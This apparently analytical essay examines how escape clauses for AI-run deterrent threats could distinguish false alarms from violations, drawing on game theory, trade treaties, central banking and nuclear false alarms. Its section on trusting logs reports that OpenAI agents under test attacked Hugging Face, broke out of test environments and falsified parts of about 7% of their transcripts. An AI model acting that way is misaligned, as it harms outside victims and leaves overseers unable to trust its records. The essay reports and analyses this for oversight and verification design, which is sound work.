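Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could go on simulating each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that both do so together. This leaves the programs slightly open to exploitation. The most that a player can gain by departing from the arrangement is

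u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff anyone can get in the game. With ε at 1%, this is about 2% of u.

The proof assumes that agents cannot disclose false information, but in a dispute over an alarm, the truth of the information is often in doubt. An agent also has to show that the code it shares controls its behaviour, and sharing the code may reveal the agent's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but can report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The two authors acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and ability to commit.

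Other researchers have found further obstacles. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs must observe each other's randomisation probabilities directly, and that they allow only a restricted range of policies. Zhu and colleagues doubt that revealing source code is always practical, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that an agent's owner may change the code after inspection. Conditional disclosure is therefore worth aiming for, but no government or company could rely on it in a crisis today.

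### Can anyone trust the logs?

Cryptography can already solve part of the forgery problem. In a signed log, a device signs each entry with a secret key and includes a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so altering or removing an entry later creates a mismatch. If an outsider regularly receives the latest fingerprint, even the log's owner can't rewrite the log unnoticed. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a fingerprint of the program a machine has loaded, and an outsider can compare it with the fingerprint of the version the owner promised to run.

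Neither technique shows that an entry was true when the device recorded it. A log can preserve the output of a broken sensor, and anyone who steals the key can sign false entries. Attestation can show which neural network is running, but not how it will behave.

AI agents may also falsify the record as they create it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of these transcripts. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, and most of the record remained usable. But an escape clause may depend on a single entry, and a signature added afterwards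 would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

Even genuine records can mislead if their owner chooses which ones to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one test but can run more in private and reveal only some results. If the sender could gain by selecting results, and the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender cannot do as well as it would if it could prove that there was only one test.

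The same difficulty arises after an alarm. Suppose a diagnostic test wrongly finds an excusing fault after 5% of violations. A violator who secretly runs 20 independent tests and shows only the best result has a 64% chance of finding an excuse. With 30 tests the chance is 79%, which is above the limit of roughly 75% in the standing example. The clause should therefore name the test and the log in advance and exclude any other evidence a party offers.

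An outside inspector has neither the 30 nor the 40 at stake, but depends on whoever grants access. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that the report pointed out any omissions important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its editorial decisions.

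A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI should not take credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of US air-crash investigators, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants less. It asks companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. An adversary deciding whether to accept a claim that an incident was an accident would probably want the commenter's stricter terms, because it would have no reason to trust an inspector whose report the accused party can edit.

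### What counts as an accident?

The parties also have to agree on what the evidence must show. The 
clause "Cancel if the crossing was accidental" leaves open whether the excuse covers an AI agent that exceeded its instructions, or an owner that ignored a warning. Each side can read the clause in its own favour, and they may not notice the disagreement until a crossing triggers the response.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem with six language models. Two copies of the same model tried to cross a small board, paying a coloured chip for each square. On some boards, each copy needed two chips from the other to reach the goal. Before moving, the copies could negotiate a contract about which squares each would pay for. In one version, a program turned the agreed terms into code and enforced them automatically.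 In another, the negotiation stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model read it before each move to decide whether the contract applied.

| Form of contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Code | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Ordinary language | 46% |

The judge seldom misread the contracts, which counts against ambiguity as the explanation. Of the 1,155 moves it approved, it got 3 wrong, each time confusing a square with one nearby. That count excludes any moves it wrongly refused. Contracts written in ordinary language also covered about as many squares as those written in code, roughly 2.6 per game when the players needed four.

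The main difference was how the players behaved outside the contract. With an ordinary-language contract, they proposed fewer than half as many extra trades as with a coded one. When they declined a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for coded contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the players relied too heavily on agreements that did not fully meet their needs.

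The study therefore does not isolate the effect of ambiguous wording, and a list of squares is much easier to interpret than a word such as "accidental". But it suggests that a loosely worded clause could do harm before anyone disputes its meaning, because the other side may take fewer precautions against accidents if it assumes the clause excuses them all. Writing the condition as code would show both sides exactly what it covers, such as a named fault in a named log, but would leave out any kind of accident that nobody had foreseen.

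### Minutes or months

Nuclear false alarms show how little time there can be to check a claim. The table gives approximate flight times as if the alarm had been real.

| Alarm | Flight time of the supposed missiles | When officers judged it false | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | 30 minutes | After about 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
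| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | 30 minutes | After about 5 minutes | The duty officer's judgement, and later the fact that no missiles arrived |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | 10 to 15 minutes | After about 8 minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

In 1979, test data entered the live American warning system, which then displayed a large Soviet attack. An escape clause that cancelled the response if independent sensors detected no attack would have worked.

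The Soviet false alarm of 1983 would have been harder to cover with a written clause. Sunlight reflected from clouds triggered a satellite warning of five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles and because he distrusted the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed the attack, but it could not yet have detected missiles beyond the horizon. Petrov later said he was certain the alarm was false only after 23 minutes. A clause that required waiting for radar would have left little time to respond to a real attack, and few drafters would have thought to include his argument about the number of missiles.

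In 1995, Russian radar operators detected a real rocket and thought that it might be an American missile fired from a submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. A second sensor would only have confirmed the launch. Norway had told Russia about the flight weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. That notice was the best evidence of the mistake, and an AI system committed to retaliating would have needed a direct way to receive it.

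None of these officers had to establish what an adversary intended or which of many possible attackers was responsible. Both questions came up in the AI incidents of 2026 and took much longer to answer.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal alert on 19 July led it to investigate its own agents, but at first nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that the same outside account appeared in its own investigation.

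OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began, on the day the two companies compared their evidence. Neither company had all the evidence on its own. They were also on good terms, whereas rival governments might refuse to compare evidence. That is one reason to have a standing channel, such as the AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

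If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 14 July whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI might honestly have said no. A sincere denial is weak evidence when a party doesn't know what its own systems have done. That party may even have the relevant signs already. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier indications that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It is hard to say whether an incident with such a history was purely an accident, but a rule of strict compensation would not require anyone to decide.

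Checking the claim that the attack was an accident took longer than finding its source. OpenAI describes its models' actions as unintended, but that is the accused party's own account. In a 29 July update to its public statement, OpenAI said that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of events. METR published its findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, but its remit did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report.

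In the other incident, a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. The Australian government received a report of the access 84 days later, on 10 September. The attribution took at most that long, because somebody may have spent part of the interval deciding whether to report the access.

A system that had to retaliate within minutes could not have used the evidence in either case, and might not even have identified whom to punish. But the victim of such an incident can usually wait without losing the ability to respond, unlike a country facing incoming missiles. In the standing example, the response recovers nothing and deters only because the other side expects it, so delaying it could leave time for an investigation.

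Even with a longer deadline, the policy needs a rule for cases in which the evidence never arrives. If it cancels the response by default, a violator can escape by keeping inspectors out until the deadline passes. If it responds by default, an innocent party with poor records suffers the response. For claims of accident, responding by default is the safer rule for deterrence, because the other side holds the records and can choose to produce them. When the committed side's own sensors give conflicting readings about whether anything happened, cancelling is less risky, provided that the other side can't cause the conflict.

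## Can costs or limits on use keep an escape clause honest?

Trade and monetary rules have had escape clauses for decades. A government that has promised low tariffs or low inflation is much like the owner of a committed policy, because when the time comes it would often rather break the promise. But a country that uses a trade rule's escape clause hurts its partners, who object, whereas a committed side that cancels its response spares the other side a loss of 40 and so gives it no reason to complain.

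### Overruling a central bank

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann published a model of a government that can override its central bank at a cost. She started from the familiar problem that governments are tempted to create unexpected inflation because it briefly raises employment. Firms and workers foresee this and set wages accordingly, so the country gets higher inflation and no extra jobs. A government can avoid the problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little in a severe recession.

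Lohmann's government therefore keeps the power to overrule the banker at a fixed cost. The government chooses the banker and the cost before anyone sets wages. Then a shock hits the economy, the banker chooses a policy, and the government either accepts it or incurs the cost and sets its own.

Some invented numbers show why the government never uses this power. Suppose its loss is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between the inflation it wants and the inflation it gets, and an override adds 4 to that loss. After a mild shock, the government wants 3% and the banker sets 2%. The loss is only 1, so an override isn't worthwhile. After a severe shock, the government wants 8% and the banker would prefer 3%. Setting 3% would give the government a loss of 25, and the banker knows it would override her and set 8%, so she sets 6% herself. The government's loss is then 4, the same as with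 an override, so it gains nothing by overruling her.

Lohmann finds that the best cost for an override is above zero but not prohibitive. If an override cost nothing, the banker would have to do whatever the government wanted, and wages would rise as before. If the cost were prohibitive, she would stay at 3% in the severe recession. Lowering the cost from a prohibitive level changes policy only after extreme shocks, when a rigid banker does the most harm, and barely changes the inflation people expect. Raising it slightly from zero lets the banker keep inflation a little below what the government wants in every period, which lowers expected inflation with almost no loss of flexibility.

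The fixed cost works because the government gains more from an override after a severe shock than after a mild one. But in the running example, the committed side saves 30 whatever set off the trigger, so a fixed cost cannot separate error from violation.

The banker's partial concession does carry over to threats. If cancelling costs the owner 20, it will cancel a full-strength response that would cost it 30. But a response at 65% of full strength would cost the owner only 19.5, so the owner would allow it. The other side would lose 26, well above the 10 it gains by crossing. False alarms would also set off this weaker response, so the concession preserves the threat but doesn't help distinguish errors from violations.

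### Too cheap or too expensive

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that repeatedly choose their tariffs. Both do better in the long run if both keep tariffs low, but in each period an unpredictable shock changes how strongly domestic firms press for protection. A government under pressure can break the low-tariff agreement, after which both keep tariffs high permanently, or it can use an escape clause, which lets it raise its tariff for one period if it publicly pays a penalty. The other government does not retaliate, partly because it may need the clause later.

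Suppose the future benefits of the agreement are worth 8 to each government. A government gains 1 from raising the tariff in an ordinary period and 12 from raising it in a crisis.

| Penalty for using the clause | Ordinary period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 5 | Keeps its tariff low | Uses the clause, then returns |
| 9 | Keeps its tariff low | Breaks the agreement for good |

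With a penalty of 0.5, both governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. A government in crisis does better to give up the 8 than to pay a penalty of 9. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical governments bargaining over the penalty in advance would choose one low enough for the agreement to last. The penalty is also self-enforcing, because a government that refuses to pay loses its partner's cooperation. An international body only has to check that the government has paid and tell the others.

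An escape clause may also help the parties reach an agreement, because they know they can leave it temporarily. Conversely, *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes the cost of reneging as a key reason that policymakers avoid strong commitments in currency policy. The owner of an AI system may likewise reject a committed policy if withdrawing from it after an error would be too costly.

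The penalty is harder to enforce for a threat. A trading partner can enforce it by withdrawing cooperation, but the target of a threat would welcome the commitment lapsing. The penalty also can't go to the target as compensation. If the owner paid the target 20 for every cancellation, a target that committed a violation and escaped the response would gain 30 instead of 10. The owner would have to pay the money to a third party or destroy it.

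Arms treaties are closer to deterrence than trade agreements are, and they seldom have temporary exits. Rosendorff and Milner find none in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, although some arms treaties allow a party to withdraw altogether after giving notice. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms than over trade. Another possible reason is that a short breach of an arms treaty can bring a lasting military advantage. If so, rivals would be less willing to tolerate a temporary exit than experience with trade agreements suggests.

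### The drift to cheaper exits

Rosendorff and Milner's prediction that governments prefer cheap exits fits the record of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Its Article XIX let a country suspend a tariff concession if imports were seriously injuring one of its industries. The exporting countries could then demand compensation and retaliate if they did not get it.

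Governments used Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the anti-dumping clause more than 2,000 times between 1970 and when Rosendorff and Milner were writing. An anti-dumping duty targets goods that a foreign firm sells for less than fair value. The importing country owes no compensation because it is accusing the exporter of unfair trade.

The same thing happened in the United States. Firms' petitions under the escape clause never averaged more than 11 a year, whereas complaints about dumping and foreign subsidies peaked at an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s.

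Governments also persuaded exporting countries to limit their own sales, in deals called voluntary export restraints. The exporters often agreed because the smaller supply raised prices, and they kept the extra revenue that a tariff would have given to the importing government.

These remedies differed in more than cost. Article XIX required the strongest proof of injury, and an export restraint could single out one country. The American figures fit two explanations of why firms avoided the escape clause. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa, who compiled the figures, thought firms avoided it because petitions under it were less likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that the petitions failed because granting them was costly for the government.

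Trade negotiators acted as though the cost of using the escape clause was at least part of the problem. The WTO's Safeguards Agreement banned voluntary export restraints and lowered that cost by removing exporting countries' right to retaliate during a safeguard's first three years, if the safeguard met certain criteria.

A committed AI system could have the same weakness. If its owner must forfeit 40 to cancel a response after a violation, the owner may look for a cheaper way to prevent the response, such as taking a sensor offline for maintenance or recording the crossing as a military exercise. If that costs only 5, the threat is no stronger than it would be with a cancellation fee of 5. A designer would therefore have to find and block every other way to prevent the response, which is probably harder than choosing the right fee.

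### Using the clause now, losing it later

A government can exaggerate the political pressure it faces, because its trading partners cannot measure it. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show that an escape clause governments can use freely is then useless. They consider an agreement with a low tariff ceiling for normal times and a higher one for emergencies. A government can set any tariff below the ceiling that applies, so it loses nothing by claiming an emergency. Every government that wants a tariff above the low ceiling therefore makes the claim, and the low ceiling has no effect.

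One remedy Bagwell and Staiger suggest is a payment to the trading partner that rises with the tariff. If governments care enough about the future, this can lead them to choose the tariffs that are best for both countries together. Bagwell and Staiger therefore question the WTO's reforms, since compensation may have kept governments honest and export restraints were themselves a kind of payment to the exporter.

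Their other main remedy is a limit on use. A government that uses the clause in one period cannot use it in the next, so it has a reason to save the clause for when it needs it most.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified version. Let the gain from using the clause vary evenly between 0 and 10 from period to period, and let the government value each period at 90% of the one before. Without a limit, it would use the clause every time. With the limit, it uses the clause only if the gain is above a threshold x, where

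x = 0.9 × (10 − x)²/20.

The fraction is the average amount by which the next period's gain exceeds x, counting any shortfall as zero. The right side is therefore what the government gives up by not having the clause available in the next period. The threshold that solves the equation is about 2.5, and the government uses the clause in about 43% of periods. If each use made the clause unavailable for five periods, the threshold would rise to about 4.9 and the government would use the clause in only one period in seven.

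The WTO's Safeguards Agreement contains a similar limit. A country that has protected an industry under the escape clause must wait as long as the protection lasted before it can protect that industry again. Bagwell and Staiger prove that their simpler rule can make governments better off than a single fixed ceiling if governments are patient and the emergency ceiling is only slightly higher than the normal one. Their proof also assumes that all levels of political pressure in the range are equally or almost equally likely. They leave open whether the WTO's courts could instead determine directly how much pressure a government faces.

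For a threat, the limit works only if the owner has more to gain by cancelling after a false alarm than after a violation. That holds in the earlier case in which responding to a violation recovers something worth 15, so that cancelling saves only 15 after a violation but 30 after a false alarm. If the threat otherwise deters, the owner expects only false alarms in future, at a rate of 2% per period. Leaving aside any discounting of the future, being barred from cancelling for n periods then costs it

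0.6n/(1 + 0.02n).

The numerator is the average loss from false alarms during the bar. The denominator corrects for the likelihood that an owner who kept the clause would use it later and be barred anyway. The resulting loss is above 15 if n is greater than 50, and it never reaches 30. With a bar of more than 50 periods, the owner therefore responds to violations and cancels after false alarms, without anyone having to prove which alarms were false.

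However, the owner would be barred from cancelling at least half the time, so the clause would stop no more than about half of the mistaken responses. The result also depends heavily on the owner's patience. An owner that values each period 2% less than the one before would cancel after a violation even if it could never cancel again.

### Suspending gold and defending pegs

Before 1914, many countries promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland (1990), in *The gold standard as a rule*, argue that Britain, and to a lesser extent the United States, treated this promise as a rule with an escape clause. The government could suspend the exchange in a wartime emergency but was expected to return to the original price afterwards. Britain suspended it in 1797, during its war with revolutionary France, and returned to the old price in 1821. Bordo and Kydland argue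 that other countries often treated the gold standard more as a desirable goal than as a rule.

*The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* counts 38 suspensions, 24 of which ended with a return to gold without a devaluation. That is a fairly good record for a promise that no outside body enforced, though more than a third of the suspensions ended otherwise.

The clause depended on a major war, which everyone can see and few governments would start just to avoid paying out gold. A government therefore could not easily fake the grounds for using the clause, whereas a false alarm is usually easy to fake. Returning to gold also restored the original gold value of banknotes for people who had kept them. But if a committed side wrongly cancels its response to a violation, restoring the threat for the next period doesn't undo the violator's gain.

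An escape clause in a currency peg can invite the pressure that makes a government use it. In the European Monetary System, which linked national currencies before the euro, countries kept their exchange rates fixed but could adjust them at a political cost. The economist Maurice Obstfeld found in *Destabilizing effects of exchange-rate escape clauses* (1996) that such a clause may make a country better off than a rate it could never change, but may also leave it much worse off.

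The danger is that expecting a devaluation can cause one. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of political standing by devaluing. If workers and lenders trust the peg, wages and interest rates stay low, and the government would lose only 6 by defending it. If they expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages and interest, the government would lose 14 by defending the peg, and so it devalues. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a shift in expectations can force a devaluation even if the peg was safe the day before.

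Britain and Italy left the European Monetary System's exchange-rate arrangement in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner think the escape clause had become too hard to use, because members had grown less tolerant of adjustments as monetary union approached. Obstfeld's model suggests that having an escape clause at all exposed the currencies to attack. We can't tell from the departures alone which explanation is right, and the two imply opposite remedies.

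A threat can fail in Obstfeld's way if the owner can pay once to switch the policy off for good. Suppose this costs 100 and each response to a crossing costs the owner 30. If the other side expects the owner to hold firm, it doesn't cross, and the owner would rather respond to a stray crossing than pay 100. But if the other side expects the owner to give in, it will keep crossing. Four responses would cost 120, so the owner does better to pay the 100 at once. The threat can therefore deter for years and then collapse, with no change to the system or its exit, because the other side has come to expect the owner to give in. A fee for each cancellation carries less of this risk than a fee for permanent withdrawal, because the owner would have to pay it at every crossing.

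### Forgiving by chance

Game theorists have studied forgiveness most closely in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player using a well-known strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

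Tit-for-tat works badly when players make errors. If one of two players using it defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first then retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points per round, instead of the 3 for mutual cooperation, until another error changes the pattern.

A generous version of tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, with a fixed probability q. The players can make q fairly large before it invites exploitation. A player who defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2. In the next round, it returns to cooperation, and its partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, in which case the player gets 0 instead of 3. If the player values both rounds equally, defecting once does not pay as long as

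3(1 − q) ≥ 2,

which means that q can be at most one third. Constant defection would bring an average of 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q per round, which is no better than 3 as long as q is at most one half. The lower limit decides the matter, so a player can forgive one defection in three. After an error, two generous players at that limit retaliate only twice on average before one of them forgives.

In the standing example, the committed side can forgive more often, up to about three violations in four, because its response is more severe relative to the gain from a violation. Like a random revocation cost, random forgiveness needs no evidence but spares violators and innocent parties at the same rate.

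Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity with two other ways of dealing with errors. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without hitting back, so the retaliation ends after one round. The Pavlov strategy changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. They ran computer tournaments and simulations in which successful strategies spread. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more effectively when the other players had adapted.

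The errors in their study were mistakes in carrying out a move, like an accidental crossing. A contrite party accepts the consequences of its accident, which works if both sides know that the accident happened. After a false alarm, the other side has done nothing wrong. If the committed side responds to the alarm, contrition works only if that side recognises its mistake and accepts retaliation. A system still relying on its faulty sensor would treat that retaliation as a new attack. Generosity is therefore safer when the two sides may disagree about what happened.

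### Threats that nobody can repeat

Tit-for-tat deters defection only if players care enough about future rounds, because its punishment comes a round later. In the game above, a player who values the next round at less than two thirds of the present one will defect even if its partner never forgives. Limits on use have the same weakness. The owner from the earlier example saves 15 by cancelling after a violation and 30 by cancelling after a false alarm. Even a permanent bar on further cancellations will stop this owner from excusing a violation only if it expects at least 35 more periods in which false alarms could occur.

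A company that threatens to publish a rival's secrets can do so only once, and a country may not survive to repeat a nuclear retaliation. Losing the right to cancel next time won't deter an owner who doesn't expect a next time. A deposit can still deter it from cancelling, because it loses the money at once, and a random draw can still spare some innocent parties. But if the response is a nuclear strike, a draw that spares the other side in three out of four false alarms still leaves a one in four chance that a false alarm starts a war.

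## Who should have the power to cancel?

If only the owner can cancel the threat, they will do so every time it is triggered, because cancelling saves them 30 whether or not the other side crossed the line. The power to cancel could instead go to both adversaries acting together, to a neutral outsider, or to a group in which a minimum number must agree. Whether the threat remains credible depends on what these holders would gain by cancelling.

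### When both sides have to sign

A joint override cancels the response only if the committed side and the other side both sign. Once the trigger has fired, even adversaries who seldom agree will both want to cancel, because the response would make the committed side lose 30 and the other side lose 40, a total of 70. They will therefore sign after a violation as readily as after a false alarm. If no money changes hands, a violator keeps its whole gain of 10.

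The committed side could refuse to sign until the other side pays. If they split equally the 70 saved by cancelling the response, each ends up 35 better off. The other side pays 5 instead of losing 40, and the committed side receives 5 instead of losing 30. A violator keeps 5 of its gain of 10, so crossing is worthwhile.

If the committed side captures a share s of the 70, the payment is 70s − 30. The payment must be at least 10 to offset the violator's gain, so s must be at least 4/7.

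| Committed side's share of the 70 | Payment by the other side | What a violator keeps | Committed side's result after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | +5 |
| 4/7 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| All of it | 40 | −30 | +40 |

The payment really has to be about 10.2, because a side that holds back also pays after false alarms.

An innocent party faces the same loss of 40 as a violator, so a committed side strong enough to extract 10 from violators will also extract 10 from the innocent. The committed side then gains 10 from a false alarm instead of losing 30, which gives it a reason to leave a faulty sensor in place. If it let the false-alarm rate rise from 2% to 20%, its income would grow from 0.2 to 2 per period. The payment needed for the threat to work would also rise to 12.5, because the other side would have to pay in 20% of periods even if it held back.

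A joint override would also undermine a fixed charge for crossings, such as the compensation of 12 considered earlier. A violator could refuse to pay the 12, then offer the committed side 5 for its signature just before the response began.

One fix is to charge a cancellation fee that neither side receives. Suppose the code accepts the two signatures only with a payment of 20, which it then destroys. Cancelling is now worth 50 to the two sides together, and if they split that equally, the other side pays 15 of the fee and the committed side pays 5. A violator therefore loses 15 to gain 10, and the committed side no longer profits from false alarms.

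If the fee is slightly above 40, the threat works however the two sides bargain. They have less than 30 left to share, so even a violator that captured all of it would lose more than 10. If the fee is above 70, they would never cancel. But even with a fee of 40, each false alarm destroys 40, compared with 70 without an override. The designer also has to know roughly what the response would do to each side.

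### Why agreements to punish come apart

Economists call it renegotiation when both parties agree, after the trigger, to replace the committed response with something they both prefer. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and both they and the teacher would be happier without the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they may not study.

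Schelling's house buyer, who would forfeit $5,000 to a third party if he paid more than $16,000, has this problem too. Suppose the seller holds out for $17,000. If the buyer walks away, the third party gets nothing, so the buyer can offer it $1,000 to cancel the bet. He then gets a house worth $20,000 to him for $18,000 in total, which is better than walking away. A seller who foresees this has no reason to accept $16,000.

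In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) studied a firm that tries to keep rivals out of its market by signing a contract with its workers. As Dewatripont and Maskin explain the model, the contract promises high severance pay, which makes layoffs so expensive that the firm would keep output high even after a rival entered. This may make entry unattractive. But once a rival has entered for good, the firm and its workers both gain by dropping the severance terms and cutting output. If they know the same facts, they will do so, and the contract therefore won't deter rivals from entering.

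*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts contracts with investments such as a new factory, which a firm can't undo by agreement. This distinction also matters for where a forfeited deposit should go. A partner who receives the deposit can agree to return part of it to the owner, who would have nobody to bargain with if the code destroyed it.

A clause that forbids renegotiation would not solve the problem in court, because courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses, as Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) note in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*. They quote a 1919 judgment by the American judge Benjamin Cardozo: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." A program on a blockchain can be harder to undo than a contract, but only if nobody can amend it, and a joint override is a way to amend it.

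### When ignorance protects a commitment

A contract can keep some of its power to commit the parties if they know different things. In Dewatripont's model, the severance contract can still deter entry if the firm or its workers have private information. Either side might misstate what it knows to get better terms, and this can prevent them from agreeing to cut output.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) finds a similar effect when one party to the contract can't see what the adversary did. In the paper's simplest example, a proposer makes either a low offer, worth 1 to the responder, or a high one, worth 3. The responder gets nothing by rejecting a low offer, so it would normally accept, and the proposer has no reason to offer more.

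Now suppose the responder first signs a contract to pay an outsider 1 more if the responder accepts an offer than if it rejects one. Accepting a low offer then gains the responder nothing, so it may as well reject. If the outsider could see that the offer was low, the two would rewrite the contract and share the 1 that rejection would waste. But an outsider who can't see the offer may suspect that it was high and that the responder only wants a discount on the fee. The outsider therefore refuses to change the terms, so the responder's threat to reject stands and the proposer makes the high offer.

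This doesn't work in every game. In a second example from Gerratana and Koçkesen, the player wants to commit to the same move whatever its opponent does. The outsider then expects the same fee in either case, so it can accept a slightly higher fee to change the contract without knowing what the opponent did, and the commitment fails.

An override co-signer who can't tell whether the other side crossed the line is harder to talk into releasing a violator, but also can't recognise a false alarm. In a joint override, the other side knows whether it crossed, so any private information must be about something else, such as how much the response would hurt it. Suppose the committed side demands 35 for its signature because it thinks the response would reduce the other side's payoff by 40. If the true figure is only 20, the other side refuses and both suffer the response. Failed bargains like this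 preserve some of the threat, but they hurt innocent parties as often as violators.

The adversary may also be unable to see the contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that a hidden contract with an agent cannot commit the employer if everyone knows that a contract exists that solves the usual problems between employer and agent, and that both have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. Terms that an employer writes for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, may then commit the agent as a side effect. By analogy, a company that, for everyday reasons, trains an AI agent to defend its network aggressively might get a more believable threat than one that secretly orders its agent to retaliate.

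Communication can undo even a visible commitment. *Commitments with Third Parties* finds that hiring an agent under an irrevocable contract helps the principal only if the principal can cut off further contact with the agent, or between the agent and the opponent. If all three can talk freely, the principal never does better than it would without an agent. A channel that lets an AI system receive a late explanation can therefore also carry an offer to settle.

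Attar and colleagues propose a way to keep a contract intact that doesn't rely on ignorance of the original facts. An employer has hired a worker whose effort it can't observe, and later offers to replace the agreed bonus with a safer wage. The original contract lets the worker privately report such an offer, after which a program tosses a coin and shows only the worker the result. One result improves the worker's terms under the original contract and the other worsens them. The worker accepts the new offer only after the bad result, so the employer expects to lose by making the offer. They also wrote a demonstration version as a smart contract.

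Their model concerns hidden effort and would be hard to adapt to threats, because somebody has to fund the better terms after a good toss. In a joint override, the funder would presumably be the other side, which has little reason to give control of its money to a system that threatens it.

### Mediators and courts

A third party has no stake in the 70, so it might refuse to cancel after a violation. Most theory about third parties in disputes, however, concerns two sides that can't agree. It usually starts from a 2000 model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, which *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) summarises and extends. In this model, two players demand incompatible shares of a fixed sum. Each may be a committed type that never gives in or a flexible type that imitates a committed one. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it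 seems that the player is committed.

Suppose both players demand 60% of the sum, each discounts the future at 10% a month, and each initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is committed. In equilibrium, each gives in at a steady rate of 20% a month, which makes the other just willing to wait. After about eleven and a half months, every flexible player has given in. The delay wastes value, and a mediator might shorten it.

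*Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning 2021) studies a technique that professional mediators use. The mediator privately asks each side whether it would accept a compromise, and announces a deal only if both say yes. This helps only if the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both have accepted. With a perfectly reliable mediator, a flexible player who says yes and hears nothing learns that its opponent refused and is probably committed, so it becomes more willing to give in. Its opponent can foresee this, and so has less reason to accept the compromise. If the mediator is occasionally unreliable, silence is weaker evidence that the opponent refused.

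An override needs an arbiter who can impose a decision that both parties dislike. Mediators can be very good at producing agreement. Fanning cites an experiment by Emery and colleagues (1991) in which separating parents were randomly assigned to mediation or a control group. The mediation group settled 89% of contested custody cases out of court, against 28% in the control group. But after a violation, the parties can reach an agreement without help, and that agreement destroys the threat.

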